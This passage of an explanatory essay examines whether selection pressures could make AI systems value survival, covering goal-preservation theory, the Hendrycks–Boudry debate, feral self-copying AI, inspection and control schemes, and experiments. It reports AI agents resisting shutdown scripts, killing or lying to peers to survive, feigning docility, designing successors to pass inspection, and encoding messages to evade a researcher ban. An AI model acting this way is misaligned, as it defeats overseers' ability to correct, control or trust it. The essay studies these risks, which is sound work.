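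Harris calls his model extremely simplified. The AIs in it don't communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs to what rivals and people are doing. They can't merge two programs or reuse parts of earlier ones, which human programmers do all the time. Leaving out reactions to rivals and people matters most for deception. Real evaluators would change their methods after discovering a trick, and real AIs might notice the new methods and change their successors. The model can't be used to predict whether the evaluators or the AIs would win.

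### Would AIs keep their goals from changing?

Locking is an assumption in Harris's model, but agents might have their own reasons to bring about something like it. An agent that wants theorems proved has a reason to give its successors the same goal, since a successor with a different goal would prove fewer theorems. This is why Omohundro's list of subgoals includes keeping the goal from changing.

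If every agent succeeded, no new values would appear, but selection would continue among the existing ones, as it did in the four-type example.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when the argument for goal preservation holds. It concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current goal. Suppose an agent that wants to prove theorems could replace this goal with counting to ten. Judged by its current goal, the change is very bad because the agent would stop proving theorems, but if the agent judges each future by the goal it would have by then, the change looks excellent because counting to ten is easy.

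*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that the goal itself must not give the agent a reason to change it. An agent that learns its goal from people's feedback, for instance, might learn that people want it to have a different one. According to the review, some common kinds of learning system don't meet the other conditions. Model-free agents, which learn what actions lead to reward without predicting the actions' consequences, don't evaluate future scenarios by their current goal. Agents that use Q-learning, a standard training method, don't predict how modifying themselves would affect their later behavior.

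Even an agent that guards its goal may allow some changes to it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated agent that makes cars and can alter its successor's reward function without losing any production. It prefers to make petrol cars, and an electric car is worth only 1 to it. The agent avoids raising that value to 2 in its successor, which might then make electric cars instead. But it has no reason to avoid a smaller increase, because the successor would still make petrol cars.

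Values can drift within that gap. Suppose a series of redesigns has raised the value an agent places on an electric car to 1.9, and then a fuel tax that no agent foresaw reduces the value of a petrol car from 2 to 1.5. The original agent would go on making petrol cars, but its successor would switch to electric ones. As with sucralose and sugar, the difference had no effect until the environment changed.

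### Errors and disobedient successors

The mathematical results on goal preservation mostly concern ideal agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes a proof that a self-modifying agent won't change how it chooses its actions, but the proof applies only to agents with enough computing resources to work out the best choice rather than approximate it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) similarly points out that the analysis by Everitt and colleagues assumes a perfect maximizer. The paper also notes that an AI might modify itself indirectly, by exploiting its own bugs, manipulating the people who control it or influencing the development of a later AI.

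Small errors add up over many redesigns. If each redesign has a 1% chance of changing the goal, only about 37% of lines will still have the original goal after 100 redesigns. With a 0.1% chance, about 90% will still have it after 100 redesigns, but only about 37% after 1,000.

An agent that makes an exact copy can compare the two files and find any error. A redesigned successor is supposed to be different, so its designer has to predict what it will want. That could be especially hard if the successor is more capable than the designer. AI developers already have this problem today, and each generation in a long lineage would have to solve it again.

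Agents that try to preserve their goals will also preserve goals they were given by mistake. Suppose an agent that wants new theorems accidentally builds a successor that wants short proofs. The successor has a reason to pass on its own goal and to resist being corrected. The designer could try to prevent this by making the successor obedient, but then each redesign has to preserve obedience too. Or the designer could keep control of the successor's computing power, which would work only as long as the successor couldn't get any elsewhere.

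Some agents would change their goals deliberately. In the report-seller example, a profit-seeker would have a reason to design a successor that liked sales, because a rival that could see the successor's goal would sell fewer reports. The proof in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that an agent affects its environment only through its actions, whereas an agent whose rivals can read its code also affects them through its goals.

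### Rivals that accept change

An agent may be able to build a successor that would multiply faster but whose values it can't check. A careful agent would refuse, while a careless rival, which doesn't mind what its successors value, would go ahead. If the two populations start out equal in size, and the careful one grows by 8% per period and the careless one by 10%, careless agents will be about 6.3 times as numerous after 100 periods.

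This would seem to favor agents without stable values, but if careless agents' values keep changing, some of their successors may come to care about keeping their goals. Suppose 1% of careless agents become careful in this way each period, and none ever change back. Careful agents would then eventually make up about 55% of the population, despite growing more slowly, because careless agents would keep joining them, much as locked copies accumulate in Harris's model.

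These careful agents would have little else in common. Each line would preserve whatever it wanted when it first became careful, so one might value theorems and another unused memory. If careful agents' checks also failed occasionally, some would become careless again, and careful agents would make up a smaller share of the population.

### How selection could end

Selection would stop if one agent gained control over all the others and decided what got copied. Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton, a term that Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) traces to a 2005 article of his. The singleton's values would then determine the future, even if a longer competition would have favored different ones.

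The time at which an agent gained permanent control would therefore matter a great deal. In the four-type example, copy-valuers make up about 43% of the population after 15 periods, useful agents 28%, survival-valuers 18% and indifferent agents 10%. If an agent chosen at random gained permanent control at that point, there would be a 57% chance that it wasn't a copy-valuer, even though copy-valuers would otherwise have eventually displaced everyone else. In practice, the agent wouldn't be chosen at random, and agents that wanted control might be more likely to gain it.

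Palladium argues that no single agent or system of values could determine the whole future, or even stay coherent within a limited sphere. A dominant agent that needed many subordinates would have trouble keeping their values from changing. If it had a million subordinates, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of changing values in a given period, about one deviant would appear per period. But it could tolerate some deviants as long as it removed them faster than they multiplied.

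Competing agents could also end selection by agreement, for example by fixing each lineage's share of computing power. This would preserve a mixture of values, whereas a singleton might leave only its own. The agreement would have to bind everyone who could otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic made a similar point about AI companies in June 2026, when it called for a verifiable way to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead.

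Suppose 100 lineages of equal size agree to grow by only 5% per period, and one secretly grows by 10%. After about 99 periods, it would be as large as the other 99 combined. Inspectors could prevent this without catching every illegal copy. If they found and deleted 5% of the cheating lineage's copies each period, it would grow by only 4.5%, and its share of the population would slowly shrink.

However, lineages that design their own successors could also design them to pass inspection. If the cheating lineage produced even one design that inspectors couldn't recognize, the number of copies of that design would keep growing by 10% while the inspectors deleted copies of the others.

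## Are today's AI systems under this kind of selection?

AI companies train today's models, decide how many instances to run, and replace old versions when they have better ones, so people do most of the selecting. Researchers disagree about how much protection this offers and how easily the thought experiment's open competition could replace it.

### The argument from competition

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if nobody designs them that way.

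He illustrates this with a story in which companies adapt AI agents to their needs. Each company gives its agent a goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, and a constraint, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options than its law-abiding rivals, so it does better whenever it can break the law undetected. Other companies copy the less scrupulous company or lose business to it.

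In the story, people give up control gradually. They check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a serious mistake they stop, because checking slows everything down. Companies then let agents run bank accounts, direct other AIs, and hire and fire staff. Countries that hold back fall behind. Agents last longer if they have become part of a power grid or financial system, or if they persuade people never to switch them off. Eventually AIs develop the next AIs, and each generation might take only minutes.

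Hendrycks thinks that this competition meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies want different agents for different jobs, which supplies variation. Agents that are more accurate or adaptable spread further, and so do agents that only seem useful. Developers reuse earlier designs, data and training methods, which counts as inheritance even without exact copying. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft then built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome.

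An agent's gain from weak constraints depends on the penalties for breaking the law. Suppose an agent earns $10 from each undetected crime, but the authorities detect 20% of its crimes, and for each of those it earns nothing and pays a fine. Crime is then profitable only if the fine is less than $40. If the agent gets better at hiding and the authorities detect only 5% of its crimes, the fine has to be more than $190 to make crime unprofitable. Selection can favor law-abiding agents only while enforcement keeps up with the agents' abilities.

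### Selfish effects and selfish motives

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behavior that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual has a selfish motive. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't know that this helps it reproduce. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly without intending to.

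Boudry and Friederich use the word "selfish" more narrowly. They would apply it to an AI agent if its own continued existence were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

Even if competition favors the behavior that Hendrycks calls selfish, the survivors needn't value their own existence. An accounting program could put human accountants out of work and spread to every office in a country without wanting anything. And an agent that did want to survive might refuse to shut down, alarm its owners, and never be run again.

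Boudry and Friederich add that talk of selfishness can mislead even when it is technically correct. Breeders propagate the genes of cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears and soft fur. One could also say that the genes cleverly manipulate breeders into copying them, but the breeders' preferences are enough to explain the same facts.

### Are AIs domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's predictions. They prefer Godfrey-Smith's scheme, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes usually have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. A population of animals is a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while the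 growth and decline of empires is a marginal one because empires don't have clearly defined offspring.

AI development differs from the clear cases of selection partly in how traits spread. Animals inherit their traits from their parents, but an AI model can also get traits from rival models, because companies borrow each other's methods. A trait that makes a model successful can therefore spread without the model's values. Suppose a model is popular because it has a better memory, and also happens to like praise. The liking for praise would spread if the model's descendants displaced all other models, but not if rival companies copied only the memory technique.

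Engineers can also predict some of the effects of a new design, so they can make large changes at once instead of relying on many small accidental ones. But Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people decide which systems to keep. They compare this with domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI systems are domesticated by the same test, because people control how they are reproduced. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5. It didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

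Breeders can select for the opposite of what blind selection would favor. They have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack them. AI companies have a similar reason to get rid of systems that seem deceitful or power-hungry. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions cover both kinds, but reply that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

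A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copied.

Hendrycks's story suggests that competition would make the breeders careless. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition hasn't had this effect on aviation or nuclear power, both of which have become safer. Passengers prefer airlines with good safety records, and governments set standards. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

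Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI can go wrong in many ways. AI systems are also opaque to their makers, although Boudry and Friederich note that farmers bred plants for centuries without understanding heredity. This sometimes went badly, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

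The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. The buyer of an AI agent may not suffer from what the agent does to other people, and may even profit from it, like the unscrupulous company in Hendrycks's story. Customers then create little pressure for safety, so most of it has to come from the law.

An AI that knew what its breeders wanted could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would already need a selfish motive to do this, so the pretense can't explain where the motive came from. But an AI could have other reasons to pretend. An agent that wants to prove theorems might hide this from developers who would otherwise retrain it to do something else. And the programs in Ofria's experiment evolved to look slow during his test without having any motives. Boudry and Friederich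 have a stronger argument when they say that selection could build up deception gradually only if developers failed to notice it and select against it over many generations.

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people control how AIs reproduce. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. After many generations, such AIs might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But planning within each lineage wouldn't prevent selection among lineages, since those that planned for faster copying could still displace the rest.

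### Could breeders lose control?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a more worried view in a PNAS paper published in April 2026. They discuss "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does.

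Some researchers think an AI's ability to evolve may matter more than whether it reaches human-level intelligence. Viruses can't think, but they evolve quickly enough to cause pandemics.

Müller and his colleagues give Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, as one example of an ecosystem, although it was sealed. Developers also use breeder selection in ordinary AI work when they repeatedly vary a model or its instructions and keep the best version. Müller and his colleagues think a few recent techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result. Because the agents write code, improvements can also make them better at improving agents.

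An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has descendants mainly if it does well on two sets of programming problems, one of which consists of bugs to fix. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose these tests. Because they did, and because none of the agents reproduces in the wild, the system is an unusually automated form of breeding.

Müller and his colleagues think breeders could lose control anyway, for several reasons. One is that farmers select for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, while developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because they have more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. His example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only play chess, while an agent that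 can write software and operate computers has skills that would help it escape if it ever had a reason to.

They also point out that breeding isn't centralized. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Even if the developer selects for docility, a platform may then select for whatever keeps users online, and a criminal may select for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced today's dogs and crops. He thinks their varied aims make it less likely that a single type, such as a selfish one, will take over. He accepts that bad breeders can do harm, as tobacco companies did by making cigarettes more addictive, but says the harm then comes from human intentions.

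Boudry's answer works as long as every copy needs a person who wants it. Suppose 99% of running AI agents multiply only when people start more of them, and their numbers grow by 5% a month. The other 1% belong to hobbyists who let them copy themselves, and their numbers double every month. The self-copying agents would outnumber the others in the eighth month, even if no more hobbyists did the same.

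Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AIs will have to judge them by their behavior, because nobody will fully understand how they work inside. Judging by behavior makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If a model fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000, a company that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail catastrophically about 100 times a day.

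Boudry notes in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have long been in this position, because until recently they could select only for traits they could see. But a bad batch of potatoes poisons a few people before farmers stop planting it, while a flawed AI model can run as millions of instances at once, all carrying the same risk.

Control can also make an AI less useful. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control, but it may take all day to do a job that a less restricted agent finishes in an hour. Müller and colleagues think this trade-off makes the problem worse, because people choosing between the agents have a reason to prefer the less controllable one.

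The two sides disagree most sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AIs already deceive people, and that deception could help them gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue texts the way people would, so in a story about a rogue AI they write what a rogue AI would say. He also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since whether it is copied doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems trying to survive.

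Boudry's argument is more convincing for a model in use, whose weights no longer change, than for one in training. If a misleading answer earns a higher score than an honest one, training strengthens the weights that produced it, and those weights are also what gets copied. Boudry replies that companies retrain models that deceive, and that newer models score better on tests of alignment. Those scores are less encouraging if the models have become better at the tests rather than more honest.

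### Usefulness without a drive to survive

Heylighen, writing in August 2026, argues that current AIs have nothing like an animal's interest in staying alive. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and repairing itself, and natural selection has given it a drive to do so. If a data center loses power, a language model stops. It doesn't try to restore the power, because staff look after the hardware. Between prompts it does nothing. Its goals come from its users, who choose AI systems for their usefulness, not for their ability to survive alone.

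*Instrumental succession* similarly warns against assuming that advanced AIs will behave like living things, since natural selection shaped people while engineers build AIs.

Heylighen's description fits a chatbot better than it fits the agents in the thought experiment, which earn money and pay for their own servers. Those agents could run out of resources, and selection could favor agents that protected their supply. So his argument explains why today's models probably lack a drive to survive, but it doesn't show that they would still lack one if people let them support themselves.

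He also rejects the argument that AIs would protect themselves as a means to other goals, because no real computer could evaluate every possible outcome. But an agent doesn't need to evaluate them all to see that it can't finish a job after someone switches it off.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, couldn't see how the purely verbal argument in Hendrycks's paper justified a probability of doom above 80%. He asked for a formal model in which people copy the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and can offer AIs contracts. He doubted that this copying would favor ruthlessness, since few people look for it when they hire an assistant.

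In economic theory, an employer can get the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk, for example by charging the worker a fixed fee and letting them keep the rest of what the work brings in. A worker who dislikes risk will do too little, but may still do a fair amount. Cowen notes that if AIs did no work at all, people might stop investing in them, so selection would favor those that worked.

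Contracts with AIs would work only if the AIs wanted something that people could withhold. Paying them in money or computing power would also give the hardest-working AIs the means to manage without people. In Lo and Zhao's model, which supplies part of what Cowen asked for, pleasing people helps an AI multiply only if people can tell helpful AIs from unhelpful ones well enough.

### Lewontin's conditions in current practice

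Today's models differ in ability, manner and how readily they refuse requests. But their values are far from random, because they learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and companies then train most of them to be helpful. If a population contains many kinds of helpfulness but hardly any wish to exist, there is little variation in that wish for selection to act on.

It can also be unclear what counts as an individual. Boudry quotes Drexler's point that one AI service may combine dozens of models, each of which runs only for a brief task. Such a service may have no lasting agent for selection to act on, although selection could still act on the models.

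The models also differ in fitness, because some run in far more instances and leave more successors than others. Companies decide this mainly by comparing costs, sales and test results, but users can change their decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users who were attached to the older model complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. GPT-4o's manner had made people fond of it, which kept it in service longer than OpenAI had planned, without the model needing to want this.

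If users' attachment to a model lowered its chance of retirement from 50% a year to 25%, its expected time in service would double from two years to four. But extra time in service doesn't produce successors. The traits that make users attached spread only if developers build them into later models, which they may well do if those traits sell subscriptions.

How faithfully values are inherited depends on the kind of copying. A new instance has the same weights as the old one, so it inherits all the values the weights produce. A new model may inherit much less, because developers can train unwanted traits out of it. Suppose a wish to survive gives a model 10% more successors than its rivals have, but developers find and remove the wish in 20% of those successors. Relative to the rivals, the number of models with the wish then shrinks by 12% each generation. If developers removed the wish from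 only 5% of successors, that number would grow by 4.5%. The wish would spread if developers removed it from fewer than about 9% of successors.

Current AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but people do most of the selecting, as breeders do. They strongly favor models that they find useful or likable, including some that only seem so. A wish to survive would spread under this kind of selection only if it made a model more attractive to its breeders, or at least escaped their notice.

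### Can today's AIs copy themselves?

An ecosystem scenario requires AIs that can reproduce without anyone's permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They think these abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, but they don't claim that evolution produced them.

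An AI that can copy itself in an experiment may still be unable to sustain a population. If each escaped program makes an average of 0.9 working copies before someone deletes it, one escape leads to about ten programs in total before the line dies out. At an average of 1.1 copies, the line could grow indefinitely. The average depends on how well the programs find computing power and hide, and on how quickly people respond. The copies would also have to differ in heritable ways before selection could change their values.

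In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A commenter on Boudry's second essay thinks the boundary between domesticated and feral AI collapsed with that attack. The attack showed that agents can act far outside the limits their developers set, but OpenAI had started those agents, and none of them gained more descendants by taking part.

The first AIs to escape wouldn't have random values either. A reader of Boudry's earlier essay points out that feral dogs differ from wolves because feral dogs descend from animals that people bred. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. Escaped AIs might likewise remain helpful for a while. How long would depend on how fast they multiplied and whether being helpful slowed their multiplying.

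### Matching safeguards to dangers

Hendrycks proposes designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. Müller and his coauthors go further. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" centralized human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that announced their paper.

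Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They would check for five properties:

- The system can start new instances by itself.
- Its memories, instructions, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can produce variation, for instance by rewriting its instructions or combining models.
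- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding deletion.
- It can act on the outside world through a browser, rented servers, robots or other means.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each agent's lineage, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

These measures address different dangers:

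| Danger | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competition rewards companies for weakening their agents' constraints | Safety rules and liability for every company | Violations may be hard to detect, and some countries may not take part |
| Breeders favor AIs that only seem honest or useful | Better tests, and selection by objective criteria as Harris suggests | Tests miss rare failures and qualities that are hard to measure |
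| Users breed harmful versions of open models | Lineage records, and versions that developers can revoke | People who want a harmful version won't keep records |
| AIs copy themselves without supervision | A ban on releasing such agents, and no independent access to servers | An accident or one determined group could be enough |
| Escaped AIs evolve to avoid deletion | Fast responses, and obedient AIs that hunt them | Each incomplete attempt favors the AIs that are hardest to delete |

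Müller and his coauthors insist on complete control because they expect partial control to select for evasion, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program have escaped, and 100 of them carry a change that makes them harder to find. Every week defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the resistant ones, and then the remaining copies triple. After three weeks only about 365 copies are left, but about 93% of them are resistant, and the number of resistant copies is growing by half every week. In the 23rd week there are a million copies again. Without the 100 resistant copies, the program would probably have been gone in about a month.

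Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be hard to stamp out. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his essay, notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, and that it took centuries of effort. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. This comparison is weaker than the one with computer viruses, because a parasite that wipes out its hosts usually dies with them, while an AI needs people only until something else can maintain its computers and electricity supply.

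Central control of AI reproduction would also be incomplete, because nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Whoever held that control would choose the selection criteria for every lineage, so a single mistake or abuse could affect all of them, whereas a mistake by one of many independent breeders might affect only that breeder's AIs.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can do harm too. During the COVID pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He is still open to regulating AI and supports the proposal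 to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

That ban would restrict far fewer legitimate uses of AI than controlling all AI reproduction would, because few of them need an agent that multiplies without permission. Enforcing it would require regulators to notice when an ordinary product was about to become such an agent. Rana and Singh's list of five properties could help, because a system can acquire them one at a time. For example, a company might have a sales agent that browses the web, rewrites its own instructions and passes its memories to later versions, while the company keeps whichever version sells most. The agent would then have every property on the list except the ability to start new instances. It would gain that ability if the company gave it a credit card and permission to rent servers.

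## What have experiments with language-model agents shown?

Researchers have put language-model agents into simulated worlds where they can starve, kill one another and sometimes reproduce. The agents often protect themselves. But to show whether selection would make them value survival, an experiment has to meet Lewontin's conditions. In this case, the agents' values must differ at the start, copies must inherit those values, and the more successful agents must leave more copies.

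An experiment that fails on all three can still show how today's models behave when their existence is at stake. Selection would start from that behavior if such models ever began to multiply on their own.

### Agents on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents controlled by language models on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. They based the setup on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents gathered resources by following simple rules. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put, and 150 to reproduce. It gained 50 by reaching a food source, and died if it ran out of energy. In some of the experiments, agents could also give energy to their neighbors, or kill them and take their energy.

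The prompt described these rules and gave the agents no goal, but it showed each agent its age, labeled as the number of steps it had survived, and a list of its descendants. An agent might have guessed from this information that the aim was to survive and reproduce, as in many video games.

When food was plentiful and agents couldn't attack or share, they reproduced without being told to, and the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers ran this experiment only with GPT-4o-mini because a growing population was expensive to run. Most agents reproduced as soon as they could, while others saved up first. But the agents all ran on the same model with the same instructions, and the researchers didn't test whether children followed their parents' habits.

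In a harsher experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude-3.5-Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. One attacker told its victim "No hard feelings" and said that its low energy forced it to act.

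The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell to zero, but Gemini-2.5-Pro still attacked half the time. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would occur about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

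In another experiment, the agents had the goal of fetching treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it led through poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as putting survival ahead of the task. But an agent that didn't value its life at all could also turn back if it expected to die before reaching the treasure, since dying would also leave the task unfinished. The models that always entered the poison got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way.

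The results also don't fit well with a single survival instinct. Gemini-2.5-Pro killed to stay alive in half its trials with no food, but walked into the poison every time. The researchers say that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked in the two-agent experiment.

### Two weeks in a simulated town

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran agents for much longer, 15 days. They ran five versions of a simulated town with more than 40 locations, with ten agents in each version. Four of the versions each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a startup that has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps small businesses build AI applications.

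Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and earned them by presenting their achievements and winning other agents' votes. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it. The prompt included a warning about this and the ultimate goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". The agents' efforts to stay alive therefore can't show that models would try to survive without being told to.

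Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's post about the study, gives these results from one representative run of each world:

| Model running the agents | Agents alive at the end | Crimes (punches, thefts and arson) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (world ended after about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

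The paper lists only 237 explicit violations for the mixed world, so the crime counts are uncertain. But crime clearly didn't decide which populations survived, because one peaceful population survived and another died, and the same was true of the two violent ones. The GPT-5-mini agents had the same instruction to survive as the others, but died because they didn't do what was needed to keep their energy up. Selection can favor a wish to survive only in agents that are able to act on it.

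The instructions also encouraged conflict. The prompt listed punching as one way an agent could restore its influence, though it also described violence as criminal. One agent's role was to create "productive conflict", including by physical confrontations, and another's was to gather secrets and take what it could.

Some agents protected themselves without committing any of these crimes. In the Claude world, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 false claims of poverty, more than in any other world. In these cases, agents that still had credits begged for more to avoid shutting down. The count is higher than the number of separate lies, because a lie told to five agents counted five times.

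Agents' behavior also depended on which other agents they lived with. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok world, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. Kade, an agent running on Claude, broke no rules in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, after a Gemini agent named Flora twice burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. If agents' behavior changes this much with their neighbors, selection may favor different traits in different populations.

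According to Emergence AI, an agent called Mira chose to die by casting the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". It doesn't seem to have expected any benefit for its peers, unlike the agents at OpenAI that risked their own tasks to help others.

None of the worlds produced a new agent. Agents could vote to create one, and those in the mixed world approved a newcomer called Lux, but Lux never appeared. So selection could only act on the original agents, as in the example of survival without copying. With ten agents in a world, luck could easily determine which ones survived.

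The company ran each world several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent, though the numbers varied. It doesn't claim that the models themselves caused the differences. It has released its prompts and logs, so other researchers can check its interpretation.

### The second Emergence World

Emergence released a second study on 15 September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days. But a Greek report, Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*, describes eight worlds and ten agents. It lists models that are newer and mostly larger than those in the first study, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3.

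This time the researchers introduced shocks, such as misinformation and phishing attacks, in which someone poses as a trusted contact. In one case, agents accepted a false claim without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day, as it had in the first study. According to a Bulgarian report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the Grok agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The other worlds lasted more than two weeks.

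The agents also developed their own ways of speaking. One agent began repeating a phrase meaning that the ledger remembers who did what, and agents used it nearly 5,000 times in 16 days. After the researchers banned contact with outsiders, Claude agents stopped using the word "contact" and put their messages in code so they could continue, according to Gazzetta.gr.

A phrase can spread like a chain letter even if no agent reproduces. Selection among phrases could, within days, change what a population of agents talks about. That change wouldn't show which agents' values were becoming more common, because an agent can repeat a phrase without caring about it.

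### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested more directly whether models will let people switch them off. It had models solve a series of simple math problems. Partway through, they received a warning that the computer would shut down if they went on to the next problem. The models could alter the script that controlled the shutdown.

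Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the script. Palisade's researchers Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported that September that some models did so even when explicitly told not to interfere. In the most extreme condition, a model resisted in 97% of runs. How often models resisted depended heavily on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown and how strongly it suggested that their own survival was at stake.

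Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same behavior in July 2025. They suspected that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

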